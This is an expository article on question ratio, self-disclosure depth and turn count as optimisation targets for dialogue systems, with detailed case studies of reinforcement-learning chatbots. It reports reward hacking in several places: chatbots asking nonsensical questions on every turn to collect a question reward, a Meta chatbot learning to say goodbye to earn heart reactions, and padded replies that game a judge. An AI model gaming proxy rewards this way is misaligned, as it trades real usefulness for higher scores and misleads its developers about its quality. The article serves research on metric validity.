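# Question Ratio, Disclosure Level and Turn Count as Optimisation Targets for Dialogue Systems

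## What is counted in a transcript and how a count becomes a target

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Examples include chatbots, tutoring programs, counselling agents and voice assistants. Most recent ones run on large language models, which are statistical models that produce text piece by piece. Developers build a dialogue system with an intended goal, such as teaching a student fractions, solving a task or leaving the user satisfied. Measuring whether the system has met this goal is usually slow and expensive, since it requires something like a test of learning or a survey of satisfaction. But the transcript is available as soon as the conversation ends, and a short program can count things in it at almost no cost.

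A proxy metric is a number that designers use because it is easier to measure than the thing they care about. Three recur in work on dialogue: how often a speaker asks questions, how much a speaker discloses, and how many turns the conversation lasts. Each can describe a conversation after the fact, but can also become a steering signal, which is a metric that an optimiser uses to decide which behaviour to keep or strengthen. An optimiser is any procedure that compares variants and prefers those with better scores.

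### Question ratio

The question ratio is the share of a speaker's turns that contain a question:

question ratio = speaker's turns with at least one question ÷ all of the speaker's turns

A counsellor who asks something in six messages out of ten has a question ratio of 0.6. The hard part is deciding what counts as a question. In *What makes a good conversation?*, See, Roller and colleagues (2019) built small-talk chatbots with an adjustable rate of questions. They used the simplest rule, that a message contains a question if and only if it contains a question mark. This rule counts "Really?" as a question but not "Tell me about your sister".

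The alternative is to count questions by dialogue act, the job an utterance does in a conversation, such as greeting, asking or answering. *Dialogue Act Modeling for Automatic Tagging and Recognition of Conversational Speech* uses 42 act labels, including several for questions. One covers questions in the form of a statement ("So you can afford to get a house?"), another the tag at the end of a sentence ("Right?"), and another the listener's "Is that right?". With these labels, a researcher can leave the last two out of the count, which isn't possible with question marks alone.

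The question ratio also depends on whether turns or sentences are counted. A message with one sentence of sympathy and two questions counts as one question turn out of one, or as two questions out of three sentences. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Power Chatbots for Collecting User Self-Reported Data*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023) had chatbots running on the language model GPT-3 interview 48 people about sleep, food, work and exercise. They labelled each turn only by its most prominent act, so a long comment ending in a short question might not be counted as a question. They also separated required questions, which asked for information on the chatbot's list, from secondary ones, which followed up on details, whereas most question ratios combine the two.

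### Three senses of disclosure

Self-disclosure is how personal and how deep the information is that speakers reveal about themselves. Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Small Talk*, take over from social psychology the distinction between breadth, the range of topics, and depth, how intimate the disclosures are. For depth they use four levels. A language model marks each message for information, thoughts and feelings, and a fixed rule turns the marks into a level: 1 if none of the three is present, 2 if those present are all shallow, 3 if exactly one is deep, 4 if two or more are. A common summary of a whole conversation is then the average:

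mean self-disclosure = sum of the levels of a speaker's turns ÷ number of those turns

Disclosure in a conversation can be summarised by the mean level, the highest level reached, or the share of turns above some level, and these measures can give different results. Somebody who makes one painful admission among nine remarks about the weather has a low mean and a high peak. Kwok and colleagues kept the depth of the user's current message fixed, varied what the user had revealed earlier, and found that models could reply differently. The difference tracked the total amount of deep disclosure more than its order or any single peak, so the depth of the latest message is a poor summary of the conversation so far.

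Studies also measure disclosure on different scales, so a score in one has no fixed equivalent in another. *Dialoging Resonance* (2021) classifies disclosure as none, factual, cognitive or emotional, and labels sentences rather than turns because one turn may hold several kinds. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) scores each message from 1 to 3 separately for information, thoughts and feelings.

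Information disclosure is something else: how much of the facts they hold a user or a simulated user reveals, and how early. A witness who describes a missing person's jacket discloses information without disclosing anything personal. For a known list of facts the formula is

information disclosure at turn t = facts revealed up to turn t ÷ facts on the list

Wei and colleagues' slot filling rate is the fraction of slots filled by the end of the conversation. Their list for sleep had five slots: bedtime, time needed to fall asleep, waking at night, time of getting up, and a rating of the night from 1 to 10. The answer "good sleep" did not fill the last slot, which required a number. Across all dialogues, the chatbots filled 79 per cent of the slots.

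Finally, answer disclosure applies to tutoring and measures how much of the solution the tutor gives away. One way to calculate it is to divide the number of steps the tutor has stated by the number in the full solution. A tutor who has written out three steps of a four-step proof scores 0.75.

### Turn count

Turn count is the number of messages in a conversation. An exchange is one message from each side, so when the speakers strictly alternate, there are half as many exchanges as turns. Studies define a turn differently. Wei and colleagues count each message as a turn, while *Dialogue Telemetry* (Panagopoulos, Perrusquía and Guo, 2026), which studies interviews with witnesses in search and rescue, counts a question and its answer as one turn. Twenty turns are therefore twenty messages in the first study and forty in the second.

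Even when the unit of counting is settled, the total number of turns combines very different kinds of turn. In the GPT-3 interviews, greetings made up 10 to 13 per cent of the turns, and the researchers told participants to move on once the conversation reached a natural end or the chatbot kept repeating itself. Under each of the four prompt designs, more than a fifth of the conversations had no natural end. The longest dialogue had 75 messages.

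### Reading the numbers off the text

Pattern matching, a search for a fixed string such as "?", takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it only works if the transcript is punctuated. Mizumoto, Yamazaki and colleagues (2023), in *Dialogue Systems Can Generate Appropriate Responses without the Use of Question Marks?*, point out that many speech recognisers don't add a question mark to a spoken question, so a voice assistant's transcript may have a question ratio near zero even when the user asked questions constantly.

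Word lists find more of the intended cases but also produce false matches. When See and colleagues lowered the probability of words like "how" and "who", they also suppressed harmless statements such as "I'm learning how to knit", and raising it could produce strings of bare question words. For self-disclosure, *Enhancing Self-Disclosure In Neural Dialog Models By Candidate Re-ranking* (2021) treats "I" and "my" as signs of a medium level and uses a keyword list for the high level. Pronouns may be a poor measure of disclosure. Razavi, Schubert and colleagues (2019, *Discourse Behavior of Older Adults Interacting With a Dialogue Agent*) had nine older adults talk with an avatar about topics that experts had graded by intimacy. The score for first-person pronouns was 9.91 on easy topics, 9.29 on medium and 9.46 on hard ones. Words per turn rose from 32 to 50 to 55, but rewarding a system for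 long answers would also reward it for drawing out rambling. The sample was small, and these results are evidence about disclosure only if harder topics draw deeper disclosure, which the researchers assumed.

A trained classifier is a model that learns the distinction from labelled examples. Its errors are less visible because they come from regularities in those examples. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020) describes a social chatbot whose first classifier recognised questions badly because it relied too heavily on the chatbot's preceding message when labelling the user's reply. A replacement that received only the user's words reached an F1 score of 0.92. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of correct items that are flagged, and 1 is a perfect score.) In speech, the words alone may not be enough. *Can Prosody Aid the Automatic Classification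 of Dialog Acts in Conversational Speech?* reports that classification from words alone often mislabelled questions as statements, so the study added features such as the final rise in pitch.

The newest method is the language-model judge, a general model that receives a written rubric and returns a score. It is not necessarily better than a trained classifier. *CARE-SD* (Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues, 2026) tested both on interviews about cybersecurity. The classifier reached an average F1 of 0.79 over three categories of disclosure. Small language models reached 0.72 to 0.80 with a plain instruction, and 0.84 to 0.88 when a surrounding program selected the context and made them quote their evidence. The test set held only 229 answers from twelve interviews, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence that one method is better. A typical error of such models is mistaking talk about a hypothetical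 incident for a confession of a real one.

The judge in *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) rates a single utterance from 0 to 3 without the preceding dialogue. It therefore can't distinguish "me too" after "I was sacked last year", which is a serious admission, from "me too" after "I like tea", which reveals almost nothing. A rubric may also leave the concept it measures undefined. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) examined 50 measurement tasks that social scientists had given to language models, and in 29 of them the prompt named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it.

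Turn count is nearly free of error once the unit is fixed, and counts of questions in written text are nearly as reliable, but depth of disclosure is much less certain. Agreement between annotators is usually measured with kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026), two human annotators reached 0.88 on whether an utterance was a question, 0.34 on whether it was an open-ended follow-up, and 0.31 on how much the chatbot disclosed about itself. The four coders in *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (2025) trained for two weeks and reached about 0.6 on two kinds of intimacy. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) reports a higher figure, 92 per cent agreement between a language model and three annotators, but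 this is probably due in part to its coarse scale, whose low level requires only that the message mention the user.

### From a count to a target

In reinforcement learning, the count becomes a reward. The system receives a number for each reply it produces and adjusts its weights to make well-rewarded replies more probable. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) gives a chatbot 0.5 for a question word in a message and another 0.5 for a question mark. It also rewards conversation length. In a conversation of N turns, message n earns γ^(N−n) × N, where γ is a discount below 1, so the messages nearest the end receive most of this reward.

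Reranking and prompt optimisation both leave the model's weights unchanged. In reranking, the system generates several candidate replies and sends the one that a scoring model rates highest, for example for self-disclosure. In prompt optimisation, a program repeatedly rewrites the prompt, runs some conversations, computes the metric, and keeps the rewrite if the metric improved. Evolutionary search does this with many prompts or settings at once, discarding the low scorers and altering and combining the rest to make new candidates.

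A designer can also set a threshold by hand. Wei and colleagues wrote "I only ask one question at a time" into their prompts after noticing that GPT-3 tended to ask several. Panagopoulos and colleagues ended simulated interviews after at most 25 exchanges. Setting a rule this way involves no automatic search, although a designer who adjusts the rule after every batch of transcripts is doing a slow search by hand.

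These routes differ in how much they can change a model's output. Reranking can only pick from responses the model was already likely to produce. Reinforcement learning can lead a model to produce text that no person would write, so practitioners often add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's word probabilities move away from those of a reference model.

A designer may want to maximise or minimise a metric, or to bring it close to a human value. In the last case, the quantity to minimise is the distance |M − M*| between the system's metric M and the human figure M*. The chatbots of See and colleagues had a control for aiming at a specific value, with setting i requesting questions in i tenths of the messages. Matching penalises overshooting, so if people ask questions in 40 per cent of their turns, a chatbot that asks in all of them scores badly. But a system can easily match the average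 without behaving like people do, for example by asking in 80 per cent of turns in half its conversations and in none in the other half. Comparing whole distributions helps, as does matching many features together. One user simulator (a language model that plays the human side of a conversation) was matched on nineteen. The human value is also only as good a standard as the people were at the task, so small talk between strangers is a doubtful model for a therapist.

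### Two conversations with the same numbers

In a hypothetical example, a user writes to a support chatbot about poor sleep. Each conversation has eight messages, alternating between the user and the chatbot. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* provides the 0-to-3 scale for rating the user's self-disclosure.

In the good conversation, the user says they have slept badly for two weeks, since starting a new job (level 2). The chatbot asks what keeps them awake. The user writes that they are ashamed of having been fired from their last job and dread it happening again (level 3). The chatbot acknowledges this and asks whether anybody has criticised their work so far. The user says nobody has, but they reread every email at midnight (level 2). The chatbot asks whether they could close the mailbox at nine. The user says they could, because they are a bookkeeper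 and nothing arrives after six (level 1). The chatbot ends with a short plan for the week.

The useless conversation opens with the same complaint (level 2), and the chatbot recommends a mattress. The user answers that their mattress is fine and describes the dismissal and the shame (level 3). The chatbot asks which sports they follow. The user replies that they follow none and that they reread emails at midnight (level 2). The chatbot asks whether they have any trouble sleeping. The user writes only that they are a bookkeeper and start early (level 1). The chatbot asks what keeps them awake, and the conversation ends.

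| | Good conversation | Useless conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's question ratio | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 |
| User's mean self-disclosure | (2 + 3 + 2 + 1) ÷ 4 = 2.0 | (2 + 3 + 2 + 1) ÷ 4 = 2.0 |
| Turn count | 8 messages, 4 exchanges | 8 messages, 4 exchanges |
| Chatbot's last three messages that build on the user's answer | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The disclosure levels even come in the same sequence, so a finer record of disclosure would not separate the two transcripts. They differ in the order of messages (advice before any question, the right question last), relevance (the sports) and response to the answer (asking about trouble the user has just described). All three are relations between messages, but the standard metrics score each message separately and add up the results. Shuffling the chatbot's four messages would leave its ratio at 0.75. The last row of the table does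 capture a relation, but it requires the kind of judgement on which annotators tend to agree least.

Panagopoulos and colleagues built a similar pair on purpose, two simulated witness interviews of twenty exchanges each. Every exchange began with a question, so the interviewer's question ratio was 1 in both. The efficient interview reached 75 to 90 per cent completeness in all eight categories of information. The other spent eight exchanges going back over location and medical needs, and finished with 40 per cent completeness on the weather and 30 per cent on the missing person's companions. An index that combined repeated questioning, similarity of the answers and lack of new information flagged both stalled stretches in that interview and nothing in the efficient one. One constructed pair is little evidence of how common such stalling is, but the result suggests that software can measure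 some relations between messages when the wanted facts are listed in advance.

### Construct validity and reward hacking

Construct validity is the degree to which a metric measures the quality it is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where nobody can observe a trait such as personality directly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) sets out its main kinds for tests of language models, and these carry over easily to transcripts.

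A metric has content validity if it covers all the important aspects of the quality it is meant to measure. As a measure of good listening, the question ratio covers how often the listener asks questions but not whether the listener took in the reply. Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same thing, such as between question marks and human labels. Discriminant validity means that the metric does not follow some different quality. Words per turn, as a measure of disclosure, may lack it and simply follow talkativeness. Well-known tests have this problem too. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that the rankings on one popular test of social bias resembled those on reasoning tests more than those on other bias tests.

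A metric has predictive validity if it correlates with an outcome outside itself. The four prompt designs of Wei and colleagues allow a rough check. Required and secondary questions together made up 31.4, 32.2, 34.4 and 34.9 per cent of turns, and the corresponding slot filling rates were 72, 77, 83 and 83 per cent. Conversation length shows no such pattern. The two designs that filled 83 per cent of the slots averaged 18.0 and 21.5 messages, the shortest and the longest of the four. Four data points prove little, but question share seems to have carried some information about success in this setting, where nobody was optimising it.

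Researchers seldom look at more than one kind of validity. Of the 42 tasks for which Desai, Card and Jacobs found any validation, 28 had evidence of only one kind, and convergent validity was by far the most common. Convergent validity is not enough for a steering signal, because a question detector can agree with human annotators almost perfectly and still give the question about sports the highest score.

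Optimising a metric, unlike only measuring it, creates a risk of reward hacking, which is behaviour that raises the measured reward while lowering the intended goal. If a speech recogniser drops question marks, the measured ratio is wrong, but no one has a reason to talk differently. Once a system is trained on the ratio, it can easily gain reward by exploiting any consistent error in the detector or by sacrificing any aspect of quality that the metric omits. The interviewing chatbots, for example, could have raised their share of questions by asking about breakfast twice, without filling another slot. The 2019 chatbots received half a point for a question word and half for a question mark, and those trained without a KL penalty asked something on every turn, in sentences that barely made sense.

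## A chatbot rewarded for asking questions

Natasha Jaques and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built the 2019 chatbots that asked something on every turn. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* describes the first experiment. Jaques, Shen and colleagues repeated it with more conversations, new raters and a partly different set of rewards in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020). The chatbots had fewer than 100 million adjustable weights, far fewer than current language models have.

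### Learning from stored conversations

The researchers first trained more than 40 chatbots on film dialogue and casual conversations from the forum Reddit. All the chatbots used recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. People then chatted with them on a website, producing 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a chatbot's reply for the first study and 46,061 for the second. The researchers removed profanity, invalid input and single-character messages from the second set, which left 45,179 pairs.

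Because each reward was computed from the transcript, the researchers could invent one months after a conversation had ended, score every stored reply with it, and train a new chatbot on the scores. The new chatbot did not talk to users until the final test. Training on a fixed batch of data like this is called offline reinforcement learning. The researchers chose it partly for safety, because a chatbot that learns live from strangers can learn abusive language from them.

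The basic algorithm was Q-learning, which estimates how much reward will follow from each possible choice:

Q(s, a) = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here s is the conversation so far and a is the next token, a word or punctuation mark from a vocabulary of 20,000. The immediate reward is r, and s′ is the conversation with the new token added. The maximum runs over all tokens a′ that could follow a, and γ, set at 0.5, discounts later rewards. A chatbot trained this way builds its reply by repeatedly choosing the token with the highest Q.

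### Rewards the chatbot can collect by itself

The 2019 chatbots received a weighted sum of seven rewards. Five were human-dependent, meaning they were based on what the user did: positive sentiment in the user's messages, a change from negative to positive sentiment, laughter (counted as occurrences of "ha"), the number of words the user typed, and the length of the conversation. The question reward was bot-controlled. The chatbot earned it by including a question word and a question mark in its own message, regardless of how the user reacted. The 2019 paper calls this reward "easily exploitable by the agent". The remaining reward was for similarity in meaning between the user's message and the reply. The paper counts it as human-dependent, but a chatbot could raise it by echoing the user.

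Questions had the largest of the seven weights, 0.157 out of a total of 1, but the smallest, for conversation length, was still 0.120. How reliably the chatbot could earn each reward mattered more than these differences in weight. Users hardly ever laughed, and when they did, the cause might have been anything in the conversation, whereas a question mark always earned the chatbot half a point. An optimiser working from a small batch of data therefore gets a much clearer signal about questions than about laughter.

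The group also trained chatbots on one reward each, and the same difference appeared when new users talked to them. The chatbot rewarded for asking questions easily obtained its reward. The one rewarded for drawing out long answers did not get the longest answers, which the researchers attributed to the batch size.

### How plain Q-learning failed

In a published transcript from the chatbot trained with plain Q-learning, the user opens with "hey, what's up?" and the reply begins "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting". The next reply begins "where did you say to me?" When the user thanks the chatbot, it repeats its first sentence word for word. Every reply contains a question and runs to the 30-token limit, sometimes stopping mid-phrase.

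Two faults probably combined here. One was that the reward gave a message the full point for questions if it had "where" near the start and a question mark anywhere, even if the words between them made no sense.

The other fault was that the method overestimated Q values. Most sequences of words never occur in a stored batch, so their Q values are little better than guesses, some too high and some too low. Taking the maximum selects the guesses that are too high. The equation then uses each inflated value to compute the value of the token before it, so the error spreads backwards through the sentence. A system that learns by trying things out would say the overvalued sentence to somebody, get a poor reaction and lower its estimate, but a system trained offline has no chance to do this.

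It is hard to say how much each fault contributed, because the plain Q-learning chatbot was trained on all the rewards together and neither paper reports a chatbot trained on the question reward alone, without safeguards. The question reward directly encouraged the constant questions. But none of the seven rewards was based on the length of the chatbot's own messages, so inflated estimates seem a likelier cause of the padding to 30 tokens, which the papers present as another exploit of the reward.

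### What the KL penalty does

The group's remedy was to keep the chatbot close to the language model it had started from, which they call the prior. The chatbot no longer maximises reward alone but

E[r(τ)]/c − KL(q‖p)

where τ is a sequence of tokens, q(τ) is the probability that the chatbot in training gives to it, and p(τ) is the probability under the prior. E[r(τ)] is the average reward when the chatbot talks in its own way. The constant c, set at 2, determines how much the reward counts against the penalty, and a larger c means a weaker reward. The penalty itself is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

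KL(q‖p) = Σ q(τ) × [log q(τ) − log p(τ)]

It is zero when the two models agree. It becomes very large when the chatbot often produces sequences that the prior considers nearly impossible.

For a single token, the chatbot's objective becomes r/c + log p − log π, where π is its own probability of choosing that token. The term log p makes improbable words expensive. The term −log π favours spreading the choice over several words, which works against collapse into a few stock phrases. If there is only one choice to make and no future to consider, the best policy has a simple form:

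π(a) is proportional to p(a) × e^(r(a)/c)

Suppose a word earns a full point. With c = 2, its probability is multiplied by about 1.65, and then all the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. A word with a prior probability of 20 per cent rises to about 29 per cent, while one with a prior probability of one in ten thousand stays below two in ten thousand. Plain Q-learning would pick either word every time if its estimated value was the highest.

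This explains why the gibberish went away. "Where did you say to me?" is improbable under a model of ordinary conversation, so the penalty for saying it is larger than any reward for asking a question. Staying near the prior also keeps the chatbot to sentences for which its estimates have some basis in data.

Two weaker safeguards did not achieve this. One made the estimates pessimistic by running the network five times with random parts switched off and keeping the lowest value. The other sampled words from the prior, much as in reranking, and had the chatbot choose the one with the highest Q. The second method produced nearly random sentences, because the Q values had drifted during training and were unreliable even for choosing among sensible words.

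However, the penalty measures plausibility and has no term for usefulness. A chatbot that asks "how are you?" in every message incurs little penalty if the prior often generates that question too. The KL-penalised chatbots mostly became cheerful and polite. One answered a greeting by wishing the user a great day, which is plausible English but has almost no content.

### How people rated the chatbots

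In the first study, 90 crowd workers gave 718 ratings after conversations of at least three turns. In the second, 80 workers gave 600 ratings after at least six turns. Both used five 7-point scales, for quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, so the total can range from 5 to 35. The studies also used different underlying language models, so scores are comparable only within a column.

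| Chatbot | 2019 total | 2020 total |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without reinforcement learning | 18.59 ± 1.76 | 16.03 ± 1.93 |
| Plain Q-learning, combined rewards | 11.91 ± 1.58 | 8.70 ± 0.97 |
| Best KL-penalised model, combined rewards | 14.67 ± 1.82 | 12.18 ± 1.59 |
| KL-penalised, questions only | 14.71 ± 1.63 | 14.05 ± 2.14 |
| KL-penalised, user sentiment only | 15.40 ± 1.49 | 14.40 ± 2.25 |
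| KL-penalised, low repetition only | not tested | 15.48 ± 1.97 |

The figures after the ± sign give 95 per cent confidence intervals, which are wide because each chatbot received only 45 ratings in the first study and 40 in the second. The KL-penalised models as a group did significantly better than the other reinforcement-learning models in both studies, and that result seems solid, but the ranking of individual rewards is not reliable. In 2019 the question-only chatbot came second among eight single-reward chatbots, behind user sentiment, and had the highest score for fluency. In 2020 it came sixth of eight. Its interval overlaps with those of all the other single-reward chatbots in both studies, so questions could be one of the better rewards or one of the worse.

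The top row is more damaging. A footnote in the 2019 paper says that reinforcement learning had not improved quality ratings over the prior, the language model before any reinforcement learning, but the main table omits the prior's score. Jaques and colleagues reported it in an appendix a year later. It was 18.59, higher than the score of any chatbot trained by reinforcement learning in the first study. In the second study, the prior again beat every reinforcement-learning model in the main comparison. Chatbots trained on a single reward came closer to it, and the one trained to avoid repetition scored 15.48, well within the margin of error.

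In 2020 the KL-penalised chatbots increased the human-dependent rewards as intended, drawing more positive sentiment and laughter from users than the baseline did, but their quality ratings were lower. The largest gap was in diversity, where the baseline scored 4.05 and the best KL-penalised model 2.65. The researchers suspected that the chatbots had narrowed their conversation to the few kinds that had earned high rewards in a limited batch. This is reward hacking by the definition used here, but it is much milder than the case of the chatbot that asked "where did you get??" twice.

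### Checking the rewards against votes

Before training the 2020 chatbots, the group tested whether its rewards measured anything users valued. Users of the website could vote each reply up or down. The researchers computed about 30 candidate rewards for every stored reply and compared the averages for upvoted, downvoted and unrated replies. Only some candidates correlated with the votes. Conversation length was not higher for upvoted replies, and the group dropped it from the rewards, though later chatbot developers still optimised for it.

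Among rewards based on the chatbot's own text, the paper's appendix lists positive sentiment, laughter and low repetition as agreeing with votes, but not questions. The paper says the group optimised the rewards that mapped onto user ratings, yet the group kept the question reward, with a weight of 0.10.

This kind of check takes little effort and can rule out poor candidates, but a reward that passes can still produce a poorly rated chatbot. Positive sentiment in the chatbot's own messages passed because upvoted replies tended to be cheerful. When the group then trained a chatbot on that reward alone, it received the lowest total of the eight, 12.05. The votes came from conversations where nobody was optimising cheerfulness, so they weren't evidence that a relentlessly cheerful chatbot would please anyone. Low repetition also passed, and it produced the best-rated chatbot of the eight. Repetition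 was a defect of these models, and it is hard to reduce it in a way that makes the conversation worse. Both rewards are bot-controlled, so a reward that the chatbot can collect alone isn't necessarily bad.

The case for a question reward is therefore modest. With a KL penalty, it produced a reasonably fluent chatbot, and in 2020 the question-only chatbot scored highest of the eight for relatedness, at 2.65 out of 7. But the reward brought no gain over the untrained baseline and showed no link to votes. It also never falls as questions accumulate, so it could only have worked if more questions were always better. See and colleagues directly tested how many questions people want.

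### Question rewards with current language models

Today's models, by contrast, rarely ask questions. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) removed the aim or the details from complete requests that people had sent to a commercial assistant. Seven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked a question in response to fewer than 11 per cent of these vague requests. They usually guessed what was missing and answered. Designers therefore have a better reason to encourage questions now than they did in 2019.

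Encouraging a model merely to ask questions still works badly. When instructed to ask for missing information, Qwen3.5-27B asked questions in response to 47.2 per cent of the vaguest requests, up from 2.0 per cent. But it also did so for 42.8 per cent of the complete requests, more than the 38.4 per cent for requests where only the aim was unclear. Although its question ratio on the vaguest requests rose more than twentyfold, the number of missing facts it recovered per question turn barely changed, from 0.37 to 0.38.

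Zhang and colleagues then trained the model with a reward for obtaining information. A question earns credit for each missing fact the user's answer supplies, up to a cap, and for the estimated quality of the final answer if the conversation continues from there. A question that uncovers nothing scores below average because it uses up a turn. The trained model asked questions in response to about 88 to 91 per cent of vague requests and only 5.2 per cent of complete ones. The user in these tests was a simulator that always answered relevant questions, and the researchers accept that real people would probably be less cooperative.

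Simpler conditions also help. *Beyond Passive Critical Thinking* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used school mathematics problems, some of which had a necessary number deleted. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer, with 0.5 added for asking when something was missing and 0.5 deducted for asking when nothing was. After training on examples and then on this reward, a small model asked for information in 97 per cent of the incomplete problems and 5.9 per cent of the complete ones. Its accuracy on the incomplete problems rose from 0.15 per cent to 73.98 per cent. This reward requires somebody to know in advance which problems are incomplete, as the researchers did because they had deleted the numbers themselves.

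Real conversations have no such labels, but an expert's behaviour can substitute for them. In *Grounded in Reality*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,600 logged conversations between pharmacists and patients and tested them on another 400. A question earned credit only if it sought something the pharmacist later found out and if it was right to continue the conversation. The researchers also excluded very general items from the list of wanted facts, such as whether a patient is pregnant. Pharmacists often ask this, and a model rewarded for the question might have asked it of nearly everybody.

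Even a reward for information has a loophole of this type. *InfoPO* (2026) rewards a question by how much the answer changes the model's next step, and it calls the risk "open-question reward hacking". A model could keep asking "Could you tell me more?" and receive long replies that greatly change its next step, yet never learn a detail it needs, such as an order number. The paper tests for this by comparing these open questions with ones that request a specific field.

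The evidence on the KL penalty has become more mixed. *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 7 billion weights without the penalty, using a language-model judge's score for its clarifying questions and a reward for correct format. Success at simulated booking tasks rose from 25.6 to 46.2 per cent, and conversations shortened from 8.12 turns to 5.82. Nothing like the 2019 gibberish appeared. Two likely reasons are that the model was scored on sentences it had just produced, so overvalued sentences could be detected, and that the judge assessed whether questions were relevant and clear. The paper still warns that its reward does not penalise excessive questions and could lead to long or repetitive ones in other settings.

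That warning is reasonable, because a judge can be exploited too. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small model to predict what a person would say next, with a very weak KL penalty (coefficient 0.001). A judge scored each prediction for completeness and similarity to the real reply. The scores rose throughout training, but the replies became wordy and full of needless affirmations. In blind comparisons with the real replies, the original model had won 36.5 per cent of the time, and the trained models never won. This seems to be the 2019 failure again, except that the padding is now fluent and so harder to notice than "how do you work for you".

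Rewards that depend on people have not proved safe either. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot at Meta to receive more heart reactions, while also rewarding helpfulness and safety and applying a KL penalty. In a live test, the most strongly optimised version received 28 per cent more hearts than the baseline. Its helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent, and the share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent. Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so the chatbot had learned to end conversations. It also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as before. The hearts in the training data came from people, but during training a model predicted them from the conversation and the chatbot's reply, so the chatbot could raise its reward by saying goodbye without any user reacting.

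## How many questions are right in small talk and in counselling

See and colleagues tested whether more questions are better by holding the question rate of their small-talk chatbots at several levels and having people rate each version.

### The question rate as a dial

The chatbots learned from PersonaChat, a collection of conversations in which two strangers each receive a few invented traits and try to get to know each other. See and colleagues controlled the question rate by conditional training. They sorted the training replies into eleven numbered groups, each with a different share of questions, and gave the network the group's number as an extra input, so that it learned what share of questions went with each number. They set one number at the start of each conversation and kept it throughout, and the network's predictions determined which messages contained questions.

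This dial interfered with a control on repetition. The original model repeated itself badly, so the researchers had added a penalty for word pairs it had already used. But questions often reuse pairs such as "do you" and "what is", so with the penalty on, the top setting produced questions in only 80 per cent of messages. The researchers had to relax the penalty to reach 99.5 per cent.

More than 100 crowd workers chatted with each version for six turns and rated it. The scores below run from 1 to 4, except for avoiding repetition, which runs from 1 to 3. The researchers corrected the scores for how strict or lenient each rater was.

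| Messages with a question | Engagingness | Listening | Avoiding repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 2.84 | 3.10 | 2.87 |
| 17.3% | 2.88 | 3.14 | 2.82 |
| 48.9% | 2.88 | 3.24 | 2.78 |
| 65.7% | 2.99 | 3.11 | 2.81 |
| 79.7% | 2.87 | 2.94 | 2.67 |
| 99.5% | 2.74 | 3.00 | 2.68 |

Engagingness, which is how much the worker enjoyed the conversation, peaks when 65.7 per cent of messages contain a question, and listening peaks at 48.9 per cent. The exact positions of these peaks are doubtful, since each score has a standard deviation of about 0.1. A version with the repetition penalty but no question control asked questions in 50.0 per cent of its messages and scored 3.10 for listening. This differs by 0.14 from the peak listening score, despite almost the same question rate, and the difference is larger than the gap between the peak and either of its neighbours in the table. The fall in engagingness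 from 2.99 to 2.74 at the top of the range is better supported, but is still less than two standard deviations of the difference.

It is also unclear whether the questions themselves caused the fall. With the repetition penalty relaxed, the 99.5 per cent version repeated its own word pairs almost ten times as often as the 65.7 per cent version, and the workers may have disliked the repetition. The original model supports this explanation. It had no repetition penalty and asked questions in 80.9 per cent of its messages, close to the 79.7 per cent version, but scored only 2.29 for engagingness against that version's 2.87. This gap of 0.58 is more than twice the difference between the best and worst question-rate settings.

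Only 11.9 per cent of workers said that the 99.5 per cent version had asked about them too much, so a developer who relied on complaints could easily have missed the lower enjoyment. See and colleagues add that they had told people to get to know each other, and that constant questions may be less welcome in ordinary social life.

Matching the human question rate would not have maximised engagingness either. People in PersonaChat asked questions in 28.8 per cent of their messages, less than half the rate of the most engaging chatbot. Yet human partners scored 3.04 for engagingness in the same test, slightly above any chatbot. A chatbot that used rarer words scored 2.96 with questions in 45.5 per cent of messages. The best question rate for a chatbot seems to depend on how good the rest of its conversation is, and a weak model may need questions to make up for dull statements.

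### Questions between people

The psychological evidence for asking more is stronger, though it covers a narrower range. In *It Doesn't Hurt to Ask*, Huang, Yeomans and colleagues (2017) had 199 pairs of strangers chat by text for 15 minutes. One person in each pair was privately told to ask either at least nine questions or at most four. Those told to ask many asked questions in 39 per cent of their turns, compared with 22 per cent for those told to ask few. Partners liked the frequent askers more, with a Cohen's d of 0.35. (Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 medium.) In a second experiment with 169 pairs, both partners received instructions. Those told to ask many questions did so in 46 per cent of their turns, compared with 22 per cent for the others, and d was 0.27. The effect did not depend on how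 many questions the partner had been told to ask.

Neither experiment comes near a question rate of 65.7 per cent. Huang and colleagues expect that liking may fall when somebody asks too much and reveals too little, so their results are compatible with an optimum at a higher rate. The results differ in the range that both studies cover. People liked each other more as the rate rose from about 20 to about 40 per cent, while the chatbots scored 2.88 for engagingness at both 17.3 and 48.9 per cent.

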